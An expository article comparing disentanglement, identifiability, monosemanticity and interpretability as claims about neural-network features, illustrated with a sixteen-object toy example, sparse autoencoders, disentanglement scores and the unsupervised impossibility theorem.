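# Identifiability, disentanglement, monosemanticity and human interpretability: four different claims about neural network features

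## Four claims about a discovered feature

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical operations, whose settings are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. The intermediate numbers it computes are unlabelled, and interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they stand for. One of its main techniques is to search a trained network for features, which are quantities inside it that track something recognisable, such as the colour of a pictured object or the language of a sentence. Researchers describe the features they find as disentangled, identifiable, monosemantic or interpretable.

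Many papers use these terms almost interchangeably. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses the heading "feature disentanglement" for methods that reduce polysemanticity, the tendency of one neuron to respond to several unrelated things. *SAEExplainer* (2026) calls one popular tool a "disentangler" and its outputs "monosemantic" in the same sentence. But the terms stand for different claims, and a set of features can satisfy one while failing another. A world of sixteen objects is small enough to check this by hand.

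Each object has a colour level *c*, from 1 (blue) through two purples to 4 (red), and a size level *s*, from 1 (tiny) to 4 (large). All sixteen pairs are equally common, so knowing an object's colour doesn't help in guessing its size. Researchers call *c* and *s* factors, meaning variables that they assume generated the data. A concept, by contrast, is a category or property that a person has in mind and can name, like "reddish". The factors here match familiar concepts, but in general they might not.

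### Activations, directions and probes

When a network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called its activation. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form that layer's activation vector. Researchers can record every activation at once for any input, and can silence or stimulate single neurons, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains for lay readers.

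Suppose a layer has two neurons, and for an object of colour *c* and size *s*, the first outputs *c* + *s* and the second *c* − *s*. An object of colour 3 and size 4 produces the activation vector (7, −1), and an object of colour 4 and size 3 produces (7, 1). The first neuron outputs 7 both times, so its output alone cannot distinguish the two objects.

Colour can still be recovered, because half the first activation plus half the second is exactly *c*. Half the first minus half the second is exactly *s*. Reading along a direction means taking a weighted sum like these. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, with a single neuron as the special case where all the weight is on one neuron. Here, a "unit" is any one number that a researcher reads off a network, whether from a neuron, a direction or some other tool,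 and a "readout" is a set of units.

One way to find the right weights is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a concept from activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to examine individual layers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), an analyst interested in stripes collects photos of striped objects and random photos, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations that the two sets produce in a layer. The direction perpendicular to the boundary between them represents "striped" in that layer. A regression probe trained on colour labels for the sixteen objects would find the weights ½ and ½.

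A probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers use steering, in which they change a unit's value while the network runs and watch the output. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a steering vector as a direction that, when scaled and added to an intermediate activation, shifts the output towards a targeted behaviour. A consistent shift is evidence that the representation causally influences the behaviour.

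In the two-neuron layer, adding (1, 1) to the activation of the object with colour 3 and size 4 turns (7, −1) into (8, 0), the activation for colour 4 and size 4, so only colour changes. Adding 1 to the first neuron alone gives (8, −1), which corresponds to colour 3.5 and size 4.5, so both properties change by half a level. A common way to make a steering vector is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation for one behaviour from the average for another. Here, subtracting the average for blue and bluish-purple objects from the average for red and reddish-purple ones gives (2, 2), which changes only colour because the two groups have the same average size.

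### Concept discovery and the sparse autoencoder

Concept discovery searches a trained network's activations for units that correspond to concepts, and people try to name them afterwards. Unlike probing, it doesn't require a researcher to know in advance what to look for or to have labels for it. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why this is useful. An off-the-shelf image classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. A concept-based explanation attributes much of the decision to "darkness", and inspecting the jack-o'-lantern training images confirms the suspicion, since most of them have dark backgrounds.

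Most methods for unsupervised concept discovery are variants of dictionary learning. Dictionary learning takes a table *A*, with one row of activations per input, and approximates it as a product, *A* ≈ *ZD*. The rows of *D* are directions, together called the "dictionary", and each row of *Z* gives the amount of each direction used to approximate one input's activations. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the methods differ only in the constraints they put on *Z* and *D*.

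For language models the usual variant is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes SAEs as shallow and wide, which is about right. An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes a long list of feature activations,

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b_i$ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from those features. Each feature owns one direction $d_i$, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the directions plus a constant:

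$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts all of this to make a two-part loss small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total size of the feature activations and so pushes most of them to zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of $d_i$, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

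An SAE normally has many more features than the layer has neurons. The reason is the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works reasonably well when few features are active together. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues later trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

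On the two-neuron layer, an SAE could in principle learn the colour direction (1, 1) and the size direction (1, −1). It would then reconstruct an object with colour 3 and size 4 perfectly, as three of the first plus four of the second, which is (7, −1). The penalty is proportional to the combined length of these two vectors, about 9.9, whereas a single vector pointing straight at (7, −1) has a length of about 7.1. A single vector is always shorter than the combined length of two vectors in different directions that add up to it, so the loss can be lower for a dictionary with a separate direction for each *combination* of colour and size than for one with a direction per factor. Training can find such a dictionary only if the encoder is able to pick out each combination.

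The loss has no term for factors, concepts or human readers, and Templeton and colleagues call it only a proxy for what they care about. Any claim that the features are disentangled, identifiable, monosemantic or interpretable therefore needs separate support.

### The four claims and where the words come from

A set of units is disentangled if each unit depends on at most one factor. The set is identifiable if every solution that fits the evidence equally well agrees with it, up to a stated ambiguity such as the order of the units. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept rather than several unrelated ones. It is interpretable, in the sense used here, if a given person can name it, predict it and use it correctly.

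"Disentangled" comes from representation learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with how networks should encode data. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) made it a goal to "disentangle the factors of variation" while discarding as little information as practical. The reasoning was that the factors behind real data tend to change independently, and only a few at a time. A stricter usage also requires a single unit per factor.

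"Identifiable" is an older term, from econometrics and statistics. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, traces the textbook problem to Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifting demand. The name itself appears in Koopmans (1949), *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, which describes a prankster who knows the true demand and supply equations of a market. He adds two thirds of one to one third of the other and presents the result as the demand equation, then mixes a false supply equation in different proportions. Both fakes have the right form, and all data that satisfy the true pair also satisfy the fake pair, so collecting more data cannot reveal the deception. The same concern arises in machine learning, where *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*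 (2026) approaches concept discovery through identifiability because many existing methods do not reliably recover one canonical set of features.

The vocabulary of monosemanticity developed among researchers who study networks neuron by neuron, in what they call the circuits programme or mechanistic interpretability. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs, rather than to some subtle property that cats and cars share. They called such neurons polysemantic and considered resolving them essentially the same problem as disentanglement, so the two terms have been blurred together since at least then. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, put "monosemanticity" in their title three years later. Their example of a polysemantic neuron, from a small language model, responds to academic citations,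 English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

"Interpretable" is the loosest of the four terms and belongs to explainable AI, which originally aimed to justify a model's decisions to the people affected by them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes the mechanistic literature for often appealing to "human-interpretable" features without formal criteria for the property. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that interpretability is always relative to someone. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. They also separate the concepts people use from the factors that cause the data. Most people have no concept for the biology that makes an apple look ripe, whereas everybody understands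 "redness", which doesn't cause any of the apple's properties.

### Four readouts of the same objects

Readout A is the earlier pair of neurons, *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*. A linear map recovers both factors exactly, but each neuron mixes them. The first neuron outputs 5 for four different objects, from the largest blue one to the smallest red one. Its correlations with colour and size are both 1/√2, or about 0.71, because the two factors contribute equally to its variance.

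This is the same problem as Koopmans's prankster, with factors in place of equations. If a readout only has to let some linear map recover the factors, A passes, as does the plain pair (*c*, *s*). Requiring uncorrelated units doesn't rule out A either, because *c* + *s* and *c* − *s* are uncorrelated. But they are not independent, since the second must be 0 when the first is 8. Koopmans remarks in a footnote that assuming independence could expose his prankster, and Leemann and colleagues use the same idea when they carry over guarantees from an older statistical method, independent component analysis. A fails their standard for success, which is stricter than linear recovery because each discovered direction must match one factor, with only the order and scale left open.

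Whether a person can interpret A depends on the concepts they use. Someone who thinks in colours and sizes cannot say what a 5 means, but a fruit grader with a single scale of ripeness that rises with both redness and size might be able to read the first unit directly. The "no" for A in the interpretability column below therefore applies to the first kind of reader.

Readout B has one unit that outputs size unchanged and another that outputs colour with its levels shuffled, so that colours 1, 2, 3, 4 become 3, 1, 4, 2. The two factors are not mixed, so changing an object's size doesn't affect the colour unit. But the correlation between the colour unit and colour is 0. (Measured from their averages, the colour levels are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the outputs are 0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −0.5. The products of these pairs sum to 0.) A linear probe on the colour unit would do no better than guessing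 the average colour every time, even though the unit determines the colour completely.

Marconato and colleagues explain the problem by imagining a person who has one knob per factor and a display of the machine's units, and who must match each unit to a name. With B, turning the colour knob moves only one unit, so the match is easy to find. But as the object goes steadily from blue to red, that unit's value jumps down, up and down again. Raising the unit from 1 to 2 turns a bluish-purple object red, and raising it from 2 to 3 turns a red object blue. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement amounts only to the no-mixing condition, which even an arbitrary shuffling of a continuous scale would satisfy. For names to carry over with their meaning, they therefore add a second condition, that the unit should on average only rise, or only fall, as the factor rises. A person could memorise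 what each value means when there are four levels, but not when colour varies continuously.

Readout C has sixteen units, one for each combination of size and colour. Each outputs 1 for its own kind of object and 0 for everything else. A person given the description "tiny and red" can predict that unit's output without error. A linear map can recover both factors here too. To get colour, for example, it multiplies each output by the colour level its unit stands for and adds the results. But every unit depends on both factors, so the "tiny and red" unit switches off if either the object's size or its colour changes. Telling whether an object is red requires checking four units, one for each size.

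Olah and colleagues define a pure feature as one that responds to only a single latent variable. By that test, a unit for "tiny and red" is not monosemantic. In practice researchers tend to use a looser definition, with some reason. One of the best-known features that Templeton and colleagues found responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a bridge, orange-red and in San Francisco, and hardly anyone would count that as three meanings. The table below uses the looser definition.

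When researchers know the true factors, they often grade a readout with the mean correlation coefficient. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses it among other scores. It takes each factor's strongest correlation with any single unit, then averages these over the factors. A, the readout that mixes the factors, scores highest at 0.71. B scores 0.5, the average of 0 for colour and 1 for size, and C scores only about 0.35. These results fit the score's definition, since it reaches 1 only when every factor has a unit that tracks it up to scale, and none of the three readouts has such a unit for colour. But the score is a poor guide to whether units mix factors or respond to one concept.

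Readout D is a single unit that fires when *c* is 3 or more. This time the observer sees only the four objects whose colour and size levels are equal. The unit fires for two of them, and "reddish", "large" and "reddish and large" describe its behaviour equally well, although "reddish" and "large" disagree on eight of the sixteen objects. A unit could be on or off for each of the twelve unseen objects, so 4,096 possible on-off units match the observations.

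More pictures of the same four objects would not help decide between the names "reddish" and "large", but a single small red object would. Lewbel makes the general point that identification, which concerns what an unlimited supply of the available kind of data could settle, comes before estimation. The jack-o'-lanterns of Leemann and colleagues are a real case of factors that occur together. The problem affects the observer's calculations as well as the names. In the two-neuron layer, the difference in means between reddish and bluish objects is (4, 0) when computed from the four visible objects, whereas all sixteen gave (2, 2). Adding (4, 0) raises both colour and size by two levels.

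Identifiability is a property of a method together with its assumptions and evidence, so a readout alone can't have it. For A, B and C, the table therefore gives the kind of recovery each readout achieves. The last column is based on a person who thinks in terms of colours and sizes.

| Readout | Disentangled | Identifiable | Monosemantic | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: *c* + *s* and *c* − *s* | No, each unit mixes both factors | Up to an invertible linear map, but not up to order and scale | No | No |
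| B: colour shuffled to 3, 1, 4, 2; size unchanged | Yes | Up to a relabelling of each unit's values, but not up to a linear map | Yes | No for the colour unit, yes for the size unit |
| C: one unit for each of the sixteen combinations | No, each unit depends on both factors | A linear map recovers both factors, but no unit matches either one | Yes, if a combination counts as one concept | Yes, unit by unit |
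| D: fires for *c* ≥ 3, seen only where *c* = *s* | Yes, but the four visible objects cannot show it | No, "reddish" and "large" fit equally well | Yes, but the visible objects leave open which concept | Not established: both names work on the visible objects, and "large" fails on eight of the sixteen |

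## Disentanglement: one unit for each factor behind the data

A photograph has millions of pixel values, but a much smaller number of causes determine them, such as where the lights are, which objects are in view, and what shapes and surfaces those objects have. These causes can interfere with each other. *Representation Learning* gives the example of a shadow that falls across an object and looks like an edge that isn't there. Researchers working on disentanglement hope that a network can separate the causes and give each one its own unit, so that people who use the network later don't have to separate them.

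### Why one unit per factor looked attractive

The oldest argument for disentanglement is that it makes a network's features reusable. Different tasks need different factors, and the person training the network often doesn't know the tasks yet. For example, a fruit sorter might need only colour, while a packing machine might need only size. A network that learned to ignore size would work for the sorter but be useless for packing. For this reason, *Representation Learning* recommends discarding as little information as practical.

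Giving each factor its own unit also reduces the number of units and examples a system needs. The readout with one unit for each combination of colour and size needs sixteen units for two factors. For ten factors with four levels each, it would need 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, while one unit per factor needs ten. And if colour and size have separate units, a system that has seen tiny blue objects and large red ones already has both values it needs to represent a tiny red one. The saving in units doesn't require one unit per factor, though, because any code whose units combine freely gets the same saving, including the pair *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*, which mixes both factors in both units.

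All this assumes that somebody knows what the factors are. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid that assumption by borrowing from physics the idea of looking for transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest alone. In their example, a single object on a grid can step sideways, step up or down, or change hue around a colour circle. Each kind of transformation affects only one property. They define a representation as disentangled if it splits into parts such that each kind of transformation changes only its own part. An agent with such a representation could ignore the colour part while planning a route, or combine a familiar colour with an unfamiliar position.

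Under this definition, the three rotation angles of an object don't count as separate factors and have to share one part, because the order of rotations matters. Turning a book 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result if the order is reversed. A part may also contain several units, which can be sensible for a factor such as hue. A single number line puts the two ends of the hue range far apart, although they are neighbours on the colour circle. Two units holding the cosine and sine of the hue angle keep them together, and a hue step of a given size is then the same linear operation anywhere on the circle. Most methods and scores of the time nevertheless required a single unit per factor.

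The definition doesn't determine the choice of moves. The moves in the grid can also be grouped so that position and colour stay mixed, and a representation that matches this grouping would be disentangled with respect to that grouping. Higgins and colleagues call such groupings possible but not natural. They suggest that an agent could find the natural ones by acting in the world, and leave the problem to later work. A claim of disentanglement therefore needs to specify the factors.

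Disentanglement was also supposed to make a representation readable, since a person who wants an object's size could look at one number and ignore the others. But separation alone doesn't guarantee readability, as the readout with shuffled colour levels showed.

### Factors that change separately and units that follow one factor

"Disentangled" can describe the factors themselves or the units a network computes. Marconato and colleagues separate these two meanings, building on the causal account in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018).

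Factors are disentangled if changing some of them by force leaves the others alone. Imagine an orchard where sunshine makes apples both redder and larger. Redness and size rise together, so they are correlated, but painting an apple red doesn't make it grow. The two factors are disentangled all the same. In symbols, with *C* for the common cause (the sunshine), $G_i$ for one factor and $G_{\mathcal{I}}$ for any selection of the others,

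$$p(G_i \mid C, do(G_{\mathcal{I}} \leftarrow g')) = p(G_i \mid C),$$

where *do* means that somebody sets those factors to new values from outside, as the painter does.

To test a representation, we hold one factor fixed, force the others to new values, and see whether each unit's output shifts. A unit passes if fixing some single factor keeps its output from shifting when the others are forced. The neuron that outputs *c* + *s* fails. With colour held at 3 and size free to vary, its average output is 5.5. Forcing the size to 4 moves the output to 7, a shift of 1.5, and holding size while forcing colour does no better. The shuffled colour unit outputs 4 for every object of colour 3, whatever its size, so its shift is zero.

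Neither property implies the other. A network trained only on orchard photographs could easily learn one unit for "red and large", because the two nearly always occur together in those photographs. That unit would be entangled even though the factors are disentangled. Photographs also can't show what would happen if a painter changed only the color, so a test based on forced changes needs either control over how the data are generated or labels good enough to imitate that control.

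### Scoring a representation

Researchers who know the true factors can measure how far a representation departs from the ideal. Eastwood and Williams (2018) introduced a widely used set of scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) added explicitness and size.

The procedure starts by training a probe to predict the *K* factors from the *L* units. The probe yields a table of importances, in which $R_{ij}$ is the share of unit *i* in predicting factor *j*, and the shares for each factor add up to 1. To score a single unit, rescale its row so that it adds up to 1 as well:

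$$P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{ik}\log_K P_{ik}.$$

The sum is the negative of the row's entropy, which measures how evenly the unit spreads its importance over the factors. A unit that matters for only one factor has an entropy of 0 and scores $D_i = 1$, while a unit that matters equally for all factors has an entropy of 1 and scores 0. The overall disentanglement score *D* is the average of the units' scores, weighted by each unit's importance.

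Now take the unit for "tiny and red" from the sixteen-unit readout. A probe that treats the levels as categories learns exactly as much from it about colour as about size, so its row is (½, ½). With two factors the logarithm has base 2, and

$$D_i = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.$$

The other fifteen units get the same score for the same reason, so the readout gets the worst possible *D* even though every unit has a clear description. The exact score depends on the probe, however. A linear probe that predicts each level's distance from the average gives the unit for colour 3 and size 4 weights of 0.5 and 1.5. That unit then scores about 0.19, and the whole readout scores about 0.09.

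Completeness, *C*, applies the same formula to the columns of the table to measure how few units it takes to capture one factor. It is 1 if a single unit captures the factor and 0 if all units contribute equally. *C* is stricter than *D* because it requires one unit per factor. Two units that encode the cosine and sine of a hue would pass on *D* but fail on *C*. Informativeness, *I*, is 1 minus the error of the best available probe.

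Explicitness, *E*, measures how powerful the probe has to be. One trains probes of increasing capacity, such as deeper and deeper decision trees, and plots their error against capacity. One then divides the area between that curve and the lowest error reached by the area under a straight line from a baseline error down to the ideal one, and subtracts the result from 1. *E* is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other, and 0 if the error falls steadily from the baseline to the ideal. Size, *S*, is *K*/*L*, or 2/16 for the sixteen-unit readout.

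The scores diverge in practice. Eastwood and colleagues computed them on about a million photographs of a robotic arm with seven known factors, including the colour and shape of the object it holds and the rotations of the arm. The table gives some of their results with a small neural network as the probe. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. A β-VAE is a VAE trained with stronger pressure to keep those numbers simple and independent.

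| Representation | D | C | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors plus noise | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| True factors, linearly mixed | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The linear mixture contains all the information about the factors in a form that the simplest probe can use, yet it is almost as entangled as a representation can be. The β-VAE is much less entangled than the plain VAE but hardly easier to use.

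Eastwood and colleagues tested how well these scores predict reuse by training simple probes on fourteen new tasks for each of thirty representations. Explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with the performance of linear probes, while *D* and *C* predicted performance much less well. But the tasks favoured explicitness, because each involved predicting either a weighted sum of the factors or whether one factor lay above its median, which is close to what *E* measures. The experiment shows that a linear probe doesn't need one unit per factor, but it doesn't test whether separate units help with control or with unfamiliar combinations of factors.

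### The impossibility theorem

All of these scores require the true factors. A method that searches a network without labels has only the data, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that the data alone cannot be enough to identify those factors.

Their theorem shows that for any two or more independent factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ with a continuous distribution, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but each mixed variable $f_i(z)$ depends on every original factor almost everywhere ($\partial f_i / \partial z_j \neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$).

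Suppose an unsupervised method, given images from some world, returns a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to *z*. Now construct a second world whose true factors are *f*(*z*), and whose image generator first undoes *f* and then draws the same picture as before. Both worlds produce the same images with the same frequencies, so the method returns the same representation in both. But in the second world, changing one true factor changes all of the *z*'s, and so changes several units at once. The method therefore fails in the second world, and no number of images would let it distinguish the two worlds.

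Two Gaussian factors make this concrete. Let $z_1$ be an object's redness and $z_2$ its size, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $z_2$ and $z_1$, which is 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means full independence. So (*u*, *v*) has the same distribution as ($z_1$, $z_2$): a round cloud of points looks the same after any rotation. If the first world draws the picture $g(z_1, z_2)$, the second can draw

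$$g\left(\frac{u - v}{\sqrt{2}}, \frac{u + v}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

which is the identical picture. An object with redness 1 and size 1 has *u* ≈ 1.41 and *v* = 0. Raising its redness to 2 gives *u* ≈ 2.12 and *v* ≈ −0.71, so both have moved. Whether the world "really" varies in redness and size, or in *u* and *v*, makes no difference to any image.

Among the sixteen objects, a test for independence revealed the mixture, because *c* − *s* had to be 0 whenever *c* + *s* was 8. The Gaussian cloud has no such corners, so Koopmans's prankster could mix these two factors without that test detecting it.

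The problem remains when the factors aren't Gaussian. The proof stretches each factor separately until it is Gaussian, rotates the result, and undoes the stretching. With two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is, but (0.84, 0.5) moves to about (0.76, 0.24). Changing only the first factor therefore changes both new variables, which are still independent and evenly spread. A plain rotation would be detectable because it would move the corners of the square that the points fill. This transformation bends the inside of the square but keeps its outline and density, so the argument depends on allowing nonlinear mixtures.

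The result has a precedent in independent component analysis, where Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent sources generally cannot be recovered from their nonlinear mixtures. Locatello and colleagues say their main novelty is explicitly constructing two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. Their proof covers only independent factors, though they expect something similar to hold for dependent ones.

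### The 2019 training study

A theorem about arbitrary data-generating processes is little guide to how the methods of the time behaved on ordinary test images, so the same paper also reported a large experiment. The experiment is now dated and used small networks and mostly artificial images, but it changed what the field accepted as evidence.

All six methods in the study were variants of the VAE. In a VAE an encoder turns an image *x* into a cloud of possible codes *z*, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that cloud. Training maximises

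$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards good reconstructions. The second penalises the encoder's cloud *q* for differing from a fixed target *p*, normally a set of independent standard Gaussians. A plain VAE has β = 1 and a β-VAE a larger value. The other variants loosened the bottleneck gradually, or penalised statistical dependence between the units in various ways. (The Gaussian target is the very distribution that looks the same after any rotation, so the target by itself gives a VAE no reason to prefer the true factors over a rotated version.)

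Locatello and colleagues trained each method on seven image datasets at six penalty strengths, with fifty random seeds per setting, and graded every model with six disentanglement scores. These settings give 12,600 models, although Bachem (2019) reports 12,800 in *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% to the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the network's starting point. A lucky run with a bad setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. This variation is a problem because no quantity available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, reliably identified the lucky runs.

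Reusing settings chosen on a different image set or score didn't help much either. The researchers chose the best setting on one seed, then checked how often it at least equalled a randomly chosen model on another seed. It did so 80.7% of the time when the image set and score stayed the same, 62.6% with a new score, and 59.3% with a new image set. When both were new, the figure was 54.9%, barely better than chance.

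They also tested the claim that disentanglement lets a classifier learn from fewer examples. For each model, they divided a classifier's accuracy with 100 labelled examples by its accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The researchers advised caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled and the classifiers only had to recover the factors. A year later, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, cited work that had found disentanglement useful for fairness, abstract visual reasoning and robotics.

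The scores were part of the problem. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, covered more than 14,000 models and found systematic differences between the scores. Some came from different definitions of disentanglement and others from different ways of estimating how units and factors relate. Two papers could therefore both report "better disentanglement" while measuring different things.

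### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out unsupervised disentanglement without inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others. People sometimes remember it as "unsupervised disentanglement is impossible", but the proof only covers methods that must work for *arbitrary* data. Locatello and colleagues wrote in the original paper that the task need not be hopeless in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit.

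The method must favour a particular set of solutions, and those solutions must match how the world actually varies. In the Gaussian example, a method that always returned redness and size would be correct only in a world that really varies that way. As Bachem puts it, one has to make assumptions about the data set and build them into the model. The alternative is supervision, which doesn't require a label for every factor. The researchers suggest letting a system act on its surroundings, telling it which images belong together, or using the order of frames in a video.

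Later work mostly starts from this point. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) calls designing suitable inductive biases a central challenge of the field, and *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) replaces statistical assumptions about the factors with conditions on how the factors produce the data.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, go further and present their result as a direct challenge to the impossibility claims. They prove that the factors can be recovered without labels if, at every point, each factor changes the observation in a direction perpendicular to the effects of all the others, and some technical conditions hold. The result is substantial, but "without compromises" overstates it, because perpendicular effects are an assumption about the world, of the kind the theorem shows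 to be necessary. For independent factors, the proof also requires that at most one be Gaussian. If redness and size are both Gaussian and change the image by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, then so do *u* and *v*, and the 45-degree rotation again goes undetected.

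## Identifiability: recovery up to a stated ambiguity

No method can find the factors behind arbitrary data without labels, so any method that succeeds without them depends on some assumption about the data. An identifiability result states the assumption and how much a method can provably recover under it. Leemann and colleagues argue that concept discovery needs such results. If a method can't recover known factors, its users have no reason to trust what it returns when the factors are unknown.

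This is a minimum requirement. A method can pass on known factors and still fail on a real network where its assumptions don't hold. But a good fit to the data is no substitute for passing. Suppose an encoder *r* turns activations into a code, and a decoder *q* rebuilds the activations from it. Pick any invertible transformation *a* of the code, apply it after the encoder, and undo it before the decoder:

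$$q\big(a^{-1}(a(r(x)))\big) = q(r(x)).$$

The reconstruction is the same for every input, while the units can be completely different. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with one unit for speech and another for music. An equally good solution can blend speech and music in both units. A sparsity penalty rules out some choices of *a*, but not necessarily all. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) likewise points out that models that generate images or text only need the right distribution to produce realistic samples, and that the field has become very good at this without learning what the internal variables stand for.

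Many methods work without an identifiability guarantee. Steering vectors can make a language model refuse requests, and chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts taken from a chess program. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues accept this, but point out that probes fail on new kinds of data and that edits to a model can stop working when a user rephrases the question. With a guarantee, researchers at least know which assumption to check beforehand, but this helps only if they can check it, which is often hard.

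### What a guarantee has to specify

In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, identifiability is a relation among three things: a class of candidate models, a rule for when two models count as equivalent, and one model *M* from the class. *M* is identifiable if every candidate *M′* that produces the same distribution of activations is equivalent to it:

$$P^{M} = P^{M'} \implies M \sim M'.$$

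The models equivalent to *M* form its equivalence class. The statement "these features are identifiable" is incomplete without a class of candidate models and a rule for equivalence. The same features may stop being identifiable if the class of candidates is larger. A looser rule for equivalence may make them identifiable again, and a rule that counts all models as equivalent makes everything identifiable.

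Each candidate consists of a distribution of the factors and a rule that turns factors into activations. According to the framework's main theorem, a transformation of the factors can cause ambiguity only if it keeps their distribution within the assumed class and also keeps the mixing rule within its class. For example, if the mixing rule is linear, all invertible linear maps meet the second condition. If the factors are independent Gaussians with variance 1, every rotation meets both conditions, as in the earlier example of the round cloud. If at most one factor is Gaussian, only reorderings and changes of sign meet both.

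### Four kinds of ambiguity

Here *z* denotes the factors and *ẑ* a readout of them. The table orders the usual equivalence classes from weak to strong by how far they separate the factors.

| The readout matches the factors up to | What stays undetermined | Example |
|---|---|---|
| any invertible linear map, *ẑ* = *Az* + *b* | which mixture of factors each unit carries | Readout A: *c* + *s* and *c* − *s* |
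| blocks | everything inside a block, where factors may mix in any invertible way | *c* + *s* and *c* − *s* in one block, brightness in another |
| reordering and element-wise distortion, *ẑⱼ* = *hⱼ*(*z*_π(j)) | the order of the units, and the scale on which each one measures its factor | Readout B: colour shuffled to 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| reordering and scaling, *ẑ* = *PSz* | the order, sign and size of the units | 3*s* and −2*c* |

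The classes can't be ranked in a single order from loosest to strictest. Blocks and distortions allow curved maps, but the linear class does not, so Readout B belongs to the third class but not to the first. Only reordering with scaling meets the conditions of all the other classes.

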